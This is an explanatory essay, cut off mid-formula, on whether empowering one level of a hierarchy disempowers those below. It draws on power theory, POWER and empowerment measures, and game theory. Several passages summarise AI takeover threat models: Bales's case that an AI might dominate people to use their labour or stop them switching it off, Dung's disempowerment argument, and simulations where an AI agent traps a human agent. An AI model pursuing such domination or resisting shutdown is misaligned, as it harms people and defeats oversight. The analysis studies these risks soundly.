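# Does giving one level of a hierarchy more power take power from the levels below?

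## The claim, and what "power" means in it

A hierarchy is an organisation arranged in levels along a chain of command or delegation, in which higher levels set tasks, limits or rewards for lower ones. Armies, firms, ministries and hospitals are hierarchies, and some of them now include AI systems that plan or assign work. A common belief is that power in a hierarchy comes from a fixed supply, and that when some agents or organisations gain it, others become subservient or obsolete. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) traces this belief from ancient Athens to present-day theorists of international relations. It also cites Benedict Anderson's account of Javanese political thought, in which the universe holds a constant quantity of power and any concentration of it in one place means less somewhere else.

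The strong form of the claim is that empowering one level necessarily disempowers the levels below, and the weak form is that it tends to. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but the weak form can hold despite many, because it depends on how often the conditions for a loss occur in practice. *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation on whether everyone's power could rise at once, relies on a similar distinction. It argues that a universal increase is possible in principle, and treats as a separate question whether such an increase might be "logically coherent yet practically impossible".

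An invented example helps to keep the terms distinct. A department has a head, an AI planning system and six analysts who work under both. The head decides what the department is for and controls the budget. The planning system breaks her aims into tasks, assigns them to the analysts, and rations data and computing time. The analysts build forecasts. Until now the head has approved every assignment, but from Monday the system will assign work without asking her. This change clearly gives the system something, but does it take anything from the analysts?

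The analysts could then become subservient or obsolete. They become subservient if they stay in the department on terms that the system sets, and obsolete if the system learns to produce the forecasts and the department no longer needs them. Each outcome makes the other less likely, though people tend to mention them together. There is little point in commanding someone whose work has no value, so an obsolete analyst may take orders from nobody, and the department usually still needs an analyst who is subservient.

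### Power-to, power-over and share of power

Power-to is an agent's capacity to bring about a wide range of outcomes it might want. Hobbes used this sense when he defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good. Hanna Pitkin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), pointed out that the word "power" goes back to verbs meaning "to be able". Power-over is an agent's capacity to get another agent to do what it would not otherwise do, which is close to the definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in 1957. Some theorists treat power-over as one kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will on others, and some think the two concepts are largely unrelated. An agent's share of power is its power as a fraction of everyone's.

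If power means a share of the total, the claim is true by definition, or very nearly. Shares always sum to one, so if the planning system's share grows, somebody else's shrinks. Suppose, crudely, that we could count the outcomes each level can bring about, and that the head starts with 40, the system with 10 and the analysts together with 50. A year later the head has 50, the system 90 and the analysts 60. The analysts can bring about more outcomes than before, but their share has fallen from 50 per cent to 30.

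The qualifier "very nearly" is needed because arithmetic does not determine which level loses power. If the system had gained 20 outcomes from the head and nothing else had changed, the level above would have lost power and the analysts would still hold half of the total. The claim about levels *below* therefore needs a further reason why the loss falls on them.

Whether a falling share matters depends on what the parties want power for. Robert Gilpin, a theorist of international relations whom Read quotes, held that one state's gain in power is necessarily another's loss, even while both grow richer, because he thought politics was about the relative position of states. That is a reasonable view of a war but a stranger one of a department, unless the analysts and the planning system are rivals for the same budget. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws a related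 distinction for whole economies in which AI does more and more of the work. In relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth in absolute terms but have less and less part in economic decisions; in absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper argues that the first could lead to the second because AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people's shrinking share of power would also reduce what they are able to do.

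Shares of power may also lack an exact meaning. Adding up the power of a head, a system and six analysts requires a common unit, and the count of outcomes above is only a convenient choice. The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected more broadly to treating power as something people hold in larger or smaller amounts, because she saw it as a relation between them.

The definition of power-to doesn't determine whether one level's gain is another's loss. The planning system might take over data cleaning, which frees the analysts to attempt forecasts they never had time for, or it might use up the computing budget on its own schedules. Its capacity grows either way, but the analysts' capacity grows in the first case and shrinks in the second. Peter Morriss, who understood power purely as ability, concluded that power is never constant-sum (that is, its total is never fixed), though he allowed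 that in some circumstances one person can gain only when another loses. Read considers this conclusion too hasty. He thinks the question becomes interesting only when one asks how one agent's power-over affects another agent's power-to. That seems right for hierarchies, where higher levels exist partly to direct lower ones.

Whether power-over disempowers people depends largely on whether it is legitimate. Suppose a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position, with the players' consent, to sharpen their skills and further their careers. She has power over them, but it would be odd to say that she disempowers them. The example comes from Amy Allen's *Rethinking Power* (1998), which criticizes feminist theories for tending to see power only as domination or only as empowerment. Chambers (2006), in *Transforming Power*, argues similarly that people in charge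 can use power over others to empower them, by convening them, asking questions and giving support, and can gain from doing so.

Some definitions rule out this possibility. In 1974, Steven Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting someone "in a manner contrary to" that person's interests. Under that definition, every exercise of power over the analysts harms them, but only because harm is part of the definition. In 2005 he widened the definition to include good effects and kept "domination" for the harmful kind. Read suspects Lukes saw that, if power always harms those under it, an oppressed group that fights back can at best replace one oppressor with another.

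### Bales on the step from AI empowerment to human disempowerment

Many writers on the risks of AI try to show that AI systems could gain vast power, then largely assume that people would lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) grants that AI systems could gain such power and asks what else would have to be true for people to lose theirs.

Bales distinguishes two senses of "power", only one of which has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains it another loses it. Domination, by which he means illegitimate power-over, has a dual nature because nobody dominates unless somebody else is dominated. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more, and the patients who recover can do more too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to.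 Money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire them. It does not follow that people will be disempowered, because the quick argument for that conclusion applies the dual nature of power-over to gains in power-to.

That leaves two ways to repair the argument, by showing either that AI systems would come to dominate people or that their power-to would in practice take something from people. To assess either, Bales splits human disempowerment into three forms, and arguing for each takes its own premises. The first is domination, described above. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build decent day-to-day lives, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful work. In disenfranchisement, they lose influence over where civilisation as a whole is going.

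Bales gives two reasons why a system that wanted power-to might also want domination, or power over people. It could use their labour, and it could stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. Both reasons hold only within a band of capability that he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below the band cannot control people, and one far above it has little to gain from their work and little to fear from their anger. If capabilities improve gradually, some system will presumably pass through the band. But Bales leaves open whether the band exists, since any system strong enough to control people might already be strong enough to do without them.

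The case for domination is also simplest if an AI system gains more by force than by trade, which he doubts. People would retaliate against a system that used force, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. A system might do better to hire people than to coerce them. Hiring could still involve some power-over, since critics have accused trade institutions of working as instruments of control, but the argument for domination then becomes longer and needs more evidence.

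The Goldilocks zone fits the department well. While the planning system needs the analysts' forecasts, there is a reason for it to direct them, and the risk is subservience. Once it can forecast better than they can, that reason disappears and the risk becomes obsolescence. In Bales's scheme, obsolescence is not a form of domination, but it could still amount to incapacitation if the analysts have no other way to make a living.

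Incapacitation depends on how broad the systems' goals are. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system with a narrow goal, to advise on a single trade within the next minute, with one that has a broad goal, to make as much money as possible with no limit on when or how. A system with narrow goals might employ people on terms that leave them better off, and might protect itself only by denying them a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now. A system with broad goals, pursued as hard as possible, has reason to extract every hour of work it can and to treat even slight interference as a threat. It also has reason to take resources without limit, including the land people live on, whether or not those people are useful or dangerous to it, so the Goldilocks zone no longer matters.

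Disenfranchisement also depends mostly on AI systems having broad goals, because a system with a modest task has little use for control over the course of civilisation. One of Bales's scenarios clearly distinguishes disenfranchisement from incapacitation. People keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide what happens there. Nobody's daily life gets worse, but humanity's share of power shrinks to almost nothing. Bales admits that some would refuse to call this disempowerment. He leaves the question open because he thinks the choice of word depends partly on how bad one judges the outcome to be.

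Bales ends with ten claims that the case for radical disempowerment draws on, including that some systems will have broadly scoped goals, that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power, and that force will beat cooperation. Not all ten have to hold. But the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the existing arguments for expecting such empowerment speculative. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who assume radically capable systems with unbounded aims, have a fairly strong case if those assumptions are right.

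Dung is far less cautious in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so a system with such goals will try it, and that if a system is able to do it and tries by 2100, it will succeed. He and Bales disagree largely about how large that range is. If Bales is right about narrow goals, many misaligned systems would have no reason to try.

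People can also lose power without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that mere disruption by AI can take it away. If the planning system corrupts the department's data every other week, the analysts cannot do their jobs, but the system gains no power. So a gain in power at one level is neither sufficient nor necessary for a loss at the levels below.

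### Less power than what?

Every statement that someone has lost power implies a comparison, but people often don't say with what. Dahl's definition has this problem too, because it depends on what the other person would *otherwise* have done. As Read notes, most of those who applied the definition assumed that people would otherwise have done what they preferred or what was in their interest, so they found power only where there was conflict.

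"Less power" can mean less than before, less than under a different policy, or less than if the parties had never met. Suppose that a year after the planning system arrives, one of the analysts could complete any of 10 projects if she chose to. This figure and the others are invented.

| Compared with | Projects open to her | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The day before the system arrived | 8 | a gain of 2 |
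| The same system, with analysts choosing their own tasks | 14 | a loss of 4 |
| No system at all, and a year of practice in doing the work herself | 12 | a loss of 2 |

All three answers are correct. The head can truthfully tell the analyst that she has more scope than last year, and the analyst can truthfully answer that the system has held her back. The comparison with a world in which they never met is the hardest to estimate, because it requires imagining a year that did not happen. If rival departments had bought similar systems and taken the clients, the figure might be 5 instead of 12, and the loss of 2 would become a gain of 5.

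The comparison with the past is probably the least useful of the three for the claim about hierarchies. The claim is that the gain above causes the loss below, but a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of other changes during the year, such as a new contract or a budget cut. Someone deciding how much authority to give the system needs to compare the policies available now, which do not include a return to last year. Kulveit and colleagues reason this way about the economy. They write that even if AI never pushed the quality of life below its present level, people would have lost the ability to direct economic resources towards ends of their own choosing, and they count this as an enormous loss.

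Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses the "never met" comparison and gives it a formula. He models a person who takes advice from an AI system that can only talk, and who follows that advice in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions. The fraction can grow with use. The person's disempowerment at time $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{\text{beh}}].$$

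The first term is the value of what the person could have attained from the starting point $x_0$ with no adviser. The second is the expected value of what actually happens from time $t$ on. Both measure value by the goals the person had at the start. An adviser that helps enough can make the difference negative. Oberman concedes that the comparison treats the person's unassisted skill as fixed, when skill fades with disuse. For example, a driver who has followed spoken directions for a year may no longer be able to find the route alone.

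In measuring the person's power, Oberman also chooses to count only what the person can *guarantee* whatever the adviser says, so the measure assumes the worst even about a helpful adviser. He proves that, if the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, a higher $\varepsilon$ never increases what the person can guarantee and never reduces the adviser's power. This theorem comes close to the strong claim, but it applies only to a person who either obeys the advice or ignores it. The model leaves out the driver who hears an odd recommendation, infers that there must be traffic ahead, and picks a third route of her own. It also leaves out an analyst who learns something from the planning system's schedule and then makes her own plan.

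*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, defines "situational disempowerment" by outcomes rather than capacity. A user is disempowered if their picture of reality is distorted, or if their value judgements and actions are not authentically their own. This definition suits the study's data, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts and they could not follow one person over time. But someone can lose power-to without being disempowered in this sense. An analyst who has forgotten how to build a forecast by hand can do less than she once could, but she would not count as disempowered if she still sees her situation accurately and acts on her own values.

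## Opposed goals: when one agent's power is another's loss

If the planning system and the analysts want incompatible things, more capacity for the system might well mean less for the analysts. To test this, we need a measure of power-to that we can apply to several agents at once and add up. One such measure, POWER, comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from numerical rewards for its actions.

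### POWER for one agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model a single agent that moves between the states of a small world and collects a reward at each step. A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most discounted reward the agent can expect, starting from state $s$, if it pursues $R$ as well as possible. POWER averages this over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of goals the agent might have:

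$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front scales the total back to the size of one step's reward, so POWER does not grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, it will choose the better of the two, and its POWER rises to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With $n$ states to choose from, its POWER is $n/(n+1)$. A third option adds 1/12 and a tenth adds less than 1/100, so an analyst who goes from one possible project to two gains far more than one who goes from nine to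 ten.

The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal in $\mathcal{D}$ is to sit in a dead end, then the dead end has the greatest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove their comparisons for *most* distributions of goals. (Empowerment, a rival measure in bits, avoids the choice by ignoring goals.) They also prove that, in many worlds where the agent could be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This formalizes the familiar argument that money and resources help with almost any goal. If many agents have a reason to gain POWER, it matters whether they can all gain it together.

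### POWER for several agents

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extended the measure to agents who affect one another's results. Its example is a team project in which each member wants something from the finished product. A member's POWER is highest if her teammates do whatever she asks, and lowest if they sabotage everything she tries. Most teams fall somewhere in between.

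Turner says in the comments that he first thought of power as the ability to enforce your will against everyone else's best efforts. Oberman's measure of what a person can guarantee, whatever an adviser recommends, is close to this. Turner decided that his first idea wasn't quite right, and he and Stavrianos settled on defining power as how well a player could do in response to the other players' behaviour, taking that behaviour as given.

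They set this up as a Bayesian game, meaning a game in which players may not know one another's goals. Each player $i$ receives a type $t_i$, which determines what that player wants. Everyone knows how likely the various combinations of types are. The players then choose actions independently, and player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(t_i,a)$ that depends on the player's own type and on the whole list of actions $a$. A strategy $\sigma_i$ is a rule that tells player $i$ what to do for each type, possibly with some randomness, and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else. If player $i$ has type $t_i$ and takes action $a_i$, the expected reward is

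$$f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})=\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(t_i,a)\big],$$

where the average runs over the other players' types and actions. The player's POWER is the best such reward, averaged over types:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

In the department, an analyst's POWER would be how well she could do, averaged over the goals she might have, if she responded perfectly to what the head, the planning system and her colleagues were already doing. It doesn't depend on how well she actually responds.

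### The constant-sum theorem

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number $c$ whatever their types and actions. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' POWERs then add up to at least $c$. The sum equals $c$ if and only if the players' strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the others' for every type.

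The proof starts by writing out the definition:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

It then replaces each player's best action with whatever that player's strategy selects. The best action is at least as good as any average of actions, so this step can lower the sum but cannot raise it:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\Big[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\Big]\;\ge\;\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\sigma_i(t_i)}\big[f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\big].$$

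But $f_i$ is itself an average over the other players' types and actions. Writing it out leaves a single average over everyone's types and everyone's actions:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\sigma_i(t_i)}\big[f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\big]=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\big[r_i(t_i,a)\big].$$

A sum of averages is the average of the sum, so the rewards can be added up first, and in a constant-sum game they always come to $c$:

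$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\big[r_i(t_i,a)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\Big[\sum_i r_i(t_i,a)\Big]=c.$$

The only inequality comes from replacing best actions with actual ones. This lowers a player's payoff unless that player already plays a best response for every type. The POWERs therefore add up to exactly $c$ when everyone plays a best response, and to more than $c$ otherwise.

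The same steps show how much more. Call the difference between what a player could have got and what the player actually gets on average a *missed gain*. Then in any game, constant-sum or not,

$$\text{total POWER}=\text{expected total reward}+\text{total missed gains}.$$

In a constant-sum game the first term is fixed, so better play can only shrink the second term, but in other games it can also raise the first.

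### Two coin games

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The matcher wins 1 and the other player loses 1 if the coins match, and the payoffs are reversed if they don't. The two payoffs always sum to zero. In a second game, here called the shared-win game, both players get 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't.

| Game | How the players play | POWER of each | Total POWER | Total reward | Missed gains |
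|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Both always show heads | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Matching pennies | Both show heads 75% of the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | Both choose at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared win | Both choose at random | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared win | Both always show heads | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared win | One always heads, one always tails | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

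When both players of matching pennies always show heads, the matcher is already winning, and the other player could win by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, although they cannot both win. Random play is the equilibrium of this game, and neither player can exploit it, so total POWER falls from 2 to 0. In the shared-win game, total POWER rises from 1 to 2 if the players agree on heads instead of playing randomly. They need some way to coordinate, because random play is also an equilibrium there and neither player can improve on it alone.

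Even in matching pennies, one player can lose POWER without the other gaining any. Suppose both players start by always showing heads, and then only the matcher's opponent switches to random play. The matcher's POWER falls from 1 to 0, but the opponent's stays at 1 because the matcher still always shows heads. Stavrianos made the general point in the comments that, in these games, improving your own play leaves your POWER unchanged and reduces everyone else's.

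One agent's gain in power exactly matches the other's loss only if their goals are opposed and both play well. Suppose the matcher becomes able to look at the other coin before choosing. She now wins every round, so at equilibrium her POWER rises from 0 to 1 and her opponent's falls from 0 to −1. People who think of power as a fixed stock seem to have this situation in mind.

The gain in the shared-win game depends on how we measure power. A player can guarantee an expected 0.5 by tossing a fair coin, and no strategy guarantees more, even after the two have agreed on heads. A measure that counts only what a player can guarantee would therefore show no gain, although both players now win every round.

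### Is the theorem obvious?

One commenter on Stavrianos and Turner's post, adamShimi, was underwhelmed by the theorem. He thought it formalized something he already found obvious, that playing better in a constant-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had first expected total POWER to be constant however people played, and had been surprised to be wrong. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of POWER as the single-agent results. After rereading the theorem, adamShimi thought Turner's first intuition had treated power as whether a player will win, while the definition measures how well a player could do if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. This made him a bit more enthusiastic, though he still wanted the post to emphasize the connection to competition for power.

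I think adamShimi was right about the equilibrium case, where the theorem mostly confirms common sense. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the less obvious part, that total POWER exceeds the constant whenever somebody plays badly. He found it odd that people should have more power collectively the worse they all play. In the last row of the table, for example, two players who miss each other every time have full POWER and win nothing. Kokotajlo suggested a separate notion of "useful power", meaning a player's share of the total in a zero-sum game. Turner thought it would be misleading to turn a quantity that varies into one that is constant by definition. The same objection applies to any attempt to prove the claim about hierarchies by measuring shares of power.

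Turner later added a more serious caveat to the copy of Stavrianos's post on his own website. The post treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now calls a misconception about how AI systems work. Training rewards shape a system's behaviour, but the system need not end up wanting reward. The theorem still holds for players with the goals it assumes, but applying it to a trained AI system requires evidence about what that system pursues.

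### Power-scarcity between the extremes

Stavrianos and Turner drew a broader idea, power-scarcity, from the theorem: in games with several agents, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They expected the effect to grow as agents become more skilled and stop leaving opportunities for others to exploit. When a commenter asked whether this held outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos answered, "We conjecture this?" They had proved only the constant-sum case. They also suspected that players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as possible, but this can't be true of every equilibrium. In the shared-win game, random play is an equilibrium that leaves both players with half.

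Most real relationships lie between these extremes, so the conjecture needs a measure of how similar two agents' goals are. A follow-up from the same project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* (2021), tried several. The most promising compares the best total the players can reach together with the total they would get if each could have their own favourite outcome:

$$\alpha=\max_a\sum_i u_i(a)-\sum_i\max_a u_i(a).$$

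Here $u_i(a)$ is player $i$'s payoff when the players take the actions $a$. If everyone can have their favourite outcome at once, as in the shared-win game, $\alpha$ is zero. In matching pennies the best total is 0 and the two favourite outcomes add up to 2, so $\alpha$ is −2. The follow-up's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where two players can help each other but each gains by cheating, also scores −2, because its best total is 4 and the favourite outcomes add up to 6. The scores are equal only because of the payoffs chosen, but they show that $\alpha$ is a poor guide to whether both players can gain. Both prisoners do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat, whereas no change of outcome in matching pennies helps both players. A hugely valuable but implausible outcome, such as winning the lottery, can also change $\alpha$ drastically. The follow-up does not connect any of its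 measures to power-scarcity.

Turner also raised the measurement problem publicly in *question about defining alignment in simple setting*, and later wrote that he considered Vanessa Kosoy's answer a solution. Her measure scores one player's choice by where its result falls between the worst and the best for the other player. The two players can score differently toward each other, which suits relationships where one side serves the other's interests and gets little in return. But the measure scores a particular way of playing the game, so we can't tell from it alone whether one player loses anything when the other gains POWER.

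### Harris's experiments

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied the middle of the range by simulating two agents on a grid, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. They first trained the human agent to pursue each of many randomly chosen goals in a fixed environment. Then they froze what it had learned and trained the AI agent against it. This order represents an AI system that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still. For every pair of positions, they calculated how much reward each agent could expect, averaged over goals. This is a looser version of POWER, because the human agent can no longer adapt to what the AI agent does.

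In their first experiments, on a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the agents' POWERs was exactly 1 when the agents had identical goals. The human agent benefited when the AI agent stood in the centre, where the AI had the most moves. When the goals were statistically unrelated, the correlation between POWERs fell to about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Harris called this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The correlation between POWERs rose to zero when the goals had a correlation of about 0.2, although that threshold depends strongly on how one blends identical and unrelated goals.

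Agents with unrelated goals can get in each other's way even when they can pass through each other. This is probably because the experiments define goals so that each agent's reward depends on where both agents stand, which lets the AI agent spoil the human agent's plans by moving. People with unrelated goals don't always care where others are, and analysts working on separate forecasts may hardly notice each other.

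Harris and his co-author ran a larger experiment in a maze of 31 cells, again with unrelated goals. They varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could share a cell. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWERs.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

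Physical obstruction made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents and worse for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. In one pair of positions, the human agent's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 when the AI agent began to block the way. A far-sighted AI agent could gain by trapping the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest in the positions where it was about to do so. Harris and his co-author noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above 0.9, though they did not publish the data.

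When the agents could share a cell, the losses were also mostly one-sided. The human agent had less POWER when the AI agent stood in a central position, but the AI agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human agent stood. This difference is partly a result of the order of training, which let only the AI agent adapt to the other, so it is weaker support than it seems to be for the fear that a stronger party gains at a weaker one's expense. Unlike the human agent, analysts would change their habits if they found the planning system in their way.

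Later work has mostly studied goal conflict and power separately. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) adapts a model of human contention to measure conflict in large groups of people and AI systems. It considers which agents are present, the problem area and how strongly the agents hold their preferences, but it does not measure power. Harris's simulations therefore remain the most direct evidence here on how power varies with the similarity of goals, though they are weak evidence about organisations.

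Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power unless we know something about its goals. If we can't rank the planning system's options, we can't tell whether it gained power when the analysts lost it. POWER produces a ranking by averaging over a chosen distribution of goals, but another distribution could reverse that ranking. Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easier to predict in agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

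Even where power is scarce, agents may not compete for it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the inference that an agent will pursue power because power would help it achieve its goals. Agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one. An analyst might produce better forecasts if she had the whole computing cluster to herself, but she may also want to stay on good terms with her colleagues.

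### Where levels come in

None of these models contains a hierarchy. The players in Stavrianos and Turner's games choose their actions independently, and no player assigns work to another. Harris's AI agent has an advantage because it learns last, not because it has authority. The only link between these results and hierarchies is the degree to which the levels' goals conflict.

Two levels can be opposed in one respect and aligned in another. If the department has 100 hours of computing time this week, every hour the planning system uses is one the analysts can't have, so their conflict over hours is constant-sum. But if they all want accurate forecasts, they are closer to the shared-win game, and better scheduling could help everyone. The head can also change which game the analysts play with one another. Dividing a fixed bonus pool by rank sets them against each other, while a bonus for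 the accuracy of the department's forecasts gives them a reason to help one another.

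## Shared environments: helping one agent at another's expense

One agent can reduce another's options without opposing its goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that runs a manager's calendar. The assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms to get her the best times, which makes it harder for her team to arrange its own work. The manager has nothing against her team's meetings, and the assistant may not know about them.

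In Harris's simulations, the agents' goals could still conflict even when they were unrelated. Studying interference apart from these conflicts requires a measure of power that doesn't involve goals.

### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether you would rather own a corkscrew than not. Most people would, even with no bottle to open, and they decide without imagining the rest of their lives with and without one. Wealth, health and freedom are attractive for a similar reason, since each leaves a person better prepared for whatever comes up.

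The measure treats an agent's actions as messages to its own future. The agent puts an action in at one end of a channel, and what its sensors register later comes out at the other. Empowerment is the most information that the channel could carry:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(S;A),\qquad I(S;A)=H(S)-H(S\mid A).$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action or sequence of actions, $S$ is what it senses afterwards, and $p(a)$ is the probability with which it picks each action. The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about what the agent will sense before its action is known. $H(S\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so the difference between them is how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty. Because the maximum is taken over $p(a)$, empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

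If every action has one certain outcome, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes it can reach. A person who can reliably reach any of four positions has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If somebody blocks two of those positions with a cabinet, she has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If only one position is left, she has 0 bits, because nothing she does changes where she ends up.

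She can also lose empowerment while every position stays open. Suppose two positions remain and the corridor is so crowded that, one time in four, she is jostled into the one she didn't choose. Her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.19. She still ends up in each position as often as before, but her choices have much less effect on which one she reaches.

Klyubin and his colleagues first measured empowerment for an agent in a ten-by-ten maze. Over five steps, the agent had 3.46 bits of empowerment in the most cramped cell and 5.52 bits in the best-placed one, or about 11 and 46 reachable positions. They also put a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could not move the box, its empowerment nearby fell because the box was in the way. When the agent could push and see the box, its empowerment rose because it could choose where the box ended up as well as where it stood. When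 the agent could push the box but not see it, the box made no difference. The same object can therefore add to one agent's power and reduce another's, depending on who can move it.

Unlike POWER, empowerment does not depend on what the agent wants. Losing two positions that nobody would ever choose reduces it by as many bits as losing two good ones. Oddly, because of the logarithm, going from 40 options to 20 also reduces empowerment by exactly 1 bit, just as going from four to two does.

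The answer also depends on how far ahead one looks. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a small room with walls one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a very long horizon, an agent in a maze can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment and the walls seem not to matter. An analyst who loses access to a server for a morning loses a good deal of empowerment over the next hour and perhaps none over the next month.

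### Three patterns

*Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, extended this way of modelling agents to several that share a world. Salge and colleagues describe three patterns that Capdepuy's work found when agents selfishly maximize their own empowerment. Sometimes one agent can gain only at another's expense, as in a zero-sum game. Sometimes selfishness leads to high empowerment for all the agents. And sometimes the agents' strategies settle into an intricate equilibrium, similar to a Nash equilibrium. In 2013 Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet fully and formally classified these situations.

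Total empowerment can change in the first pattern, although the pattern is easy to confuse with dividing a fixed stock. Suppose two people share four rooms, and neither can enter a room that the other has claimed. If each person has two rooms, each has 1 bit of empowerment and the total is 2 bits. If one of them takes a third room, she gains 0.58 bits and the other person loses 1 bit, so the total falls to 1.58 bits even though the number of rooms is fixed.

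Other agents can also increase an agent's empowerment. In one of Capdepuy's simulations, agents could sense only how densely other agents were packed in each direction. An agent alone in empty space had almost no empowerment because it sensed the same thing wherever it went, while an agent in a tight crowd could not move. Populations that evolved to maximize individual empowerment formed elaborate structures between these extremes. The agents got in each other's way, but they also served as landmarks, so moving changed what an agent sensed.

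### Other agents' actions as noise

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating empowerment when several agents move continuously and affect one another. In the model, each agent sends a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions add noise to that signal. Engineers use the same kind of model, called an interference channel, for several pairs of radios that transmit on one frequency.

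Shah and colleagues first calculate how the whole system would move if no agent acted, then how a small push by each agent would change every agent's later state, including its own. Each agent can act only a limited amount, and concentrates its action where its own influence is easiest to distinguish from the noise. When one agent changes how it acts, the noise changes for the others, so the procedure cycles through the agents until they reach a Nash equilibrium.

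If each agent controls and senses only a single number, their formula for agent $n$ reduces to

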